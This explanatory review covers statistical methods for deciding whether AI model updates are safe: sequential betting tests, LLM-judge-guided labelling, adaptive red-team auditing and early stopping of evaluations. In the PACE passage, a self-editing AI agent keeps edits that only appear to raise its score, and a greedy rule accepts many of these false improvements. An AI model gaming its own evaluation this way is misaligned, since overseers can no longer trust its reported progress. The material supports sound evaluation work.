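A developer often wants to know only whether a new version is better or worse than the last. Zhou, Xie and Liu's method, SOLD, scores each question 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. It tests whether the average score is above a chosen tolerance, below minus that tolerance, or in between. It runs four bets at once and reaches a decision when the relevant ones reach 40 instead of 20, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision at 5% or less no matter when labelling stops.

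People have to label the answers, so SOLD uses a language model as a judge to choose which ones they see. A bad judge makes the test slower but doesn't raise the error limit. SOLD labels a question more often if a surprise there would cause a large betting loss. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual approach, labelling mostly the answers the judge is unsure about, can work very badly with betting. One confident mistake by the judge on a rarely labelled question would bankrupt the gambler, so every bet has to be tiny. On four updates tested with MMLU-Pro, labelling questions at random without the judge took on average 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD.

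*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) saves labels by skipping questions on which the two versions agree, because identical predictions must have identical losses. The method can't be used if the score comes from a judge's verdict, which may vary even when the answers don't.

SOLD's guarantee covers one update on one pool of questions. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns that repeated releases use up both the error budget and the tolerance. If a developer accepts any update that makes its model no more than 1 percentage point worse, ten correct decisions could leave the model 10 points worse. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed earlier one. It must still test each version against the absolute safety limit, since a model no worse than its predecessor may be just as dangerous.

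*BRIDGE* (2026) also gives a procedure for deciding whether to accept an update chosen from many candidates, but its bound describes how the procedure performs over a population of tasks and does not show whether one deployed model is safe.

Such tests are most clearly needed when an AI agent keeps editing itself. *PACE* (2026) compares an e-process with a greedy rule that keeps any edit that seems to raise the score. Between 33% and 53% of the edits the greedy rule accepted were false improvements. The e-process accepted none of these false improvements and still found the one real improvement at every setting. An online false discovery rule with a fixed schedule missed that improvement when its error level was 1%. Because there was only one real improvement to find, the experiment gives little evidence about how often the e-process would miss others.

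### Letting auditors follow the failures

Red-teamers usually test more where they have found problems. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each new case based on the results of earlier ones. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum standard in every group of cases that makes up at least, say, 5% of use. Under this hypothesis, betting on failure is never favourable in any group, so the auditor can move freely between groups. The auditor raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

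Passing the system is harder. A second bet tests the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this claim is useful until the auditor has tested that many cases, because until then its chance of correctly passing a system is no higher than its error rate.

The method was tested on questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with simulated failures in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the failures were could detect them in 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed them and passed the system. Those passes were correct only in the sense that these auditors would not have found the failures, but a reader could easily take them as proof that there were none. A pass shows that the system is sound only if the auditor would have found any serious failure. The method also doesn't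 estimate how common failures are in general use.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, the early-stopping software from *Knowing When to Stop*, is designed to produce a precise estimate rather than a decision. It can stop when a 97% credible interval is less than 5 percentage points wide, for example, or when more data barely narrow the interval. In tests with nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 items and 10 attempts per item, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

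A precise estimate may not settle a safety decision. An interval from 3% to 7% is narrow enough for optstop to stop, but the checkpoint could still be above or below a 5% limit. Optstop also guarantees the width of the interval but not how often it contains the true value. In one simulation, its intervals should have contained the true value 94% of the time but did so only about 80%.

Stopping early is riskiest when the behaviour is rare, because a model that has never succeeded at a dangerous task quickly gets a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target. The nine tests didn't exercise this safeguard because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but *Knowing When to Stop* reports separate checks of it. The items must also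 appear in random order, and evaluators have to turn on that option themselves.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying optstop first in "shadow mode", in which the full evaluation runs as usual and the software records when it would have stopped. A safety team could use this to see which suites waste the most computing time, then stop those early and use the time saved to run new prompts on the checkpoints it has to clear. It would still need a rule that limits false clearances when deciding whether to clear a checkpoint.
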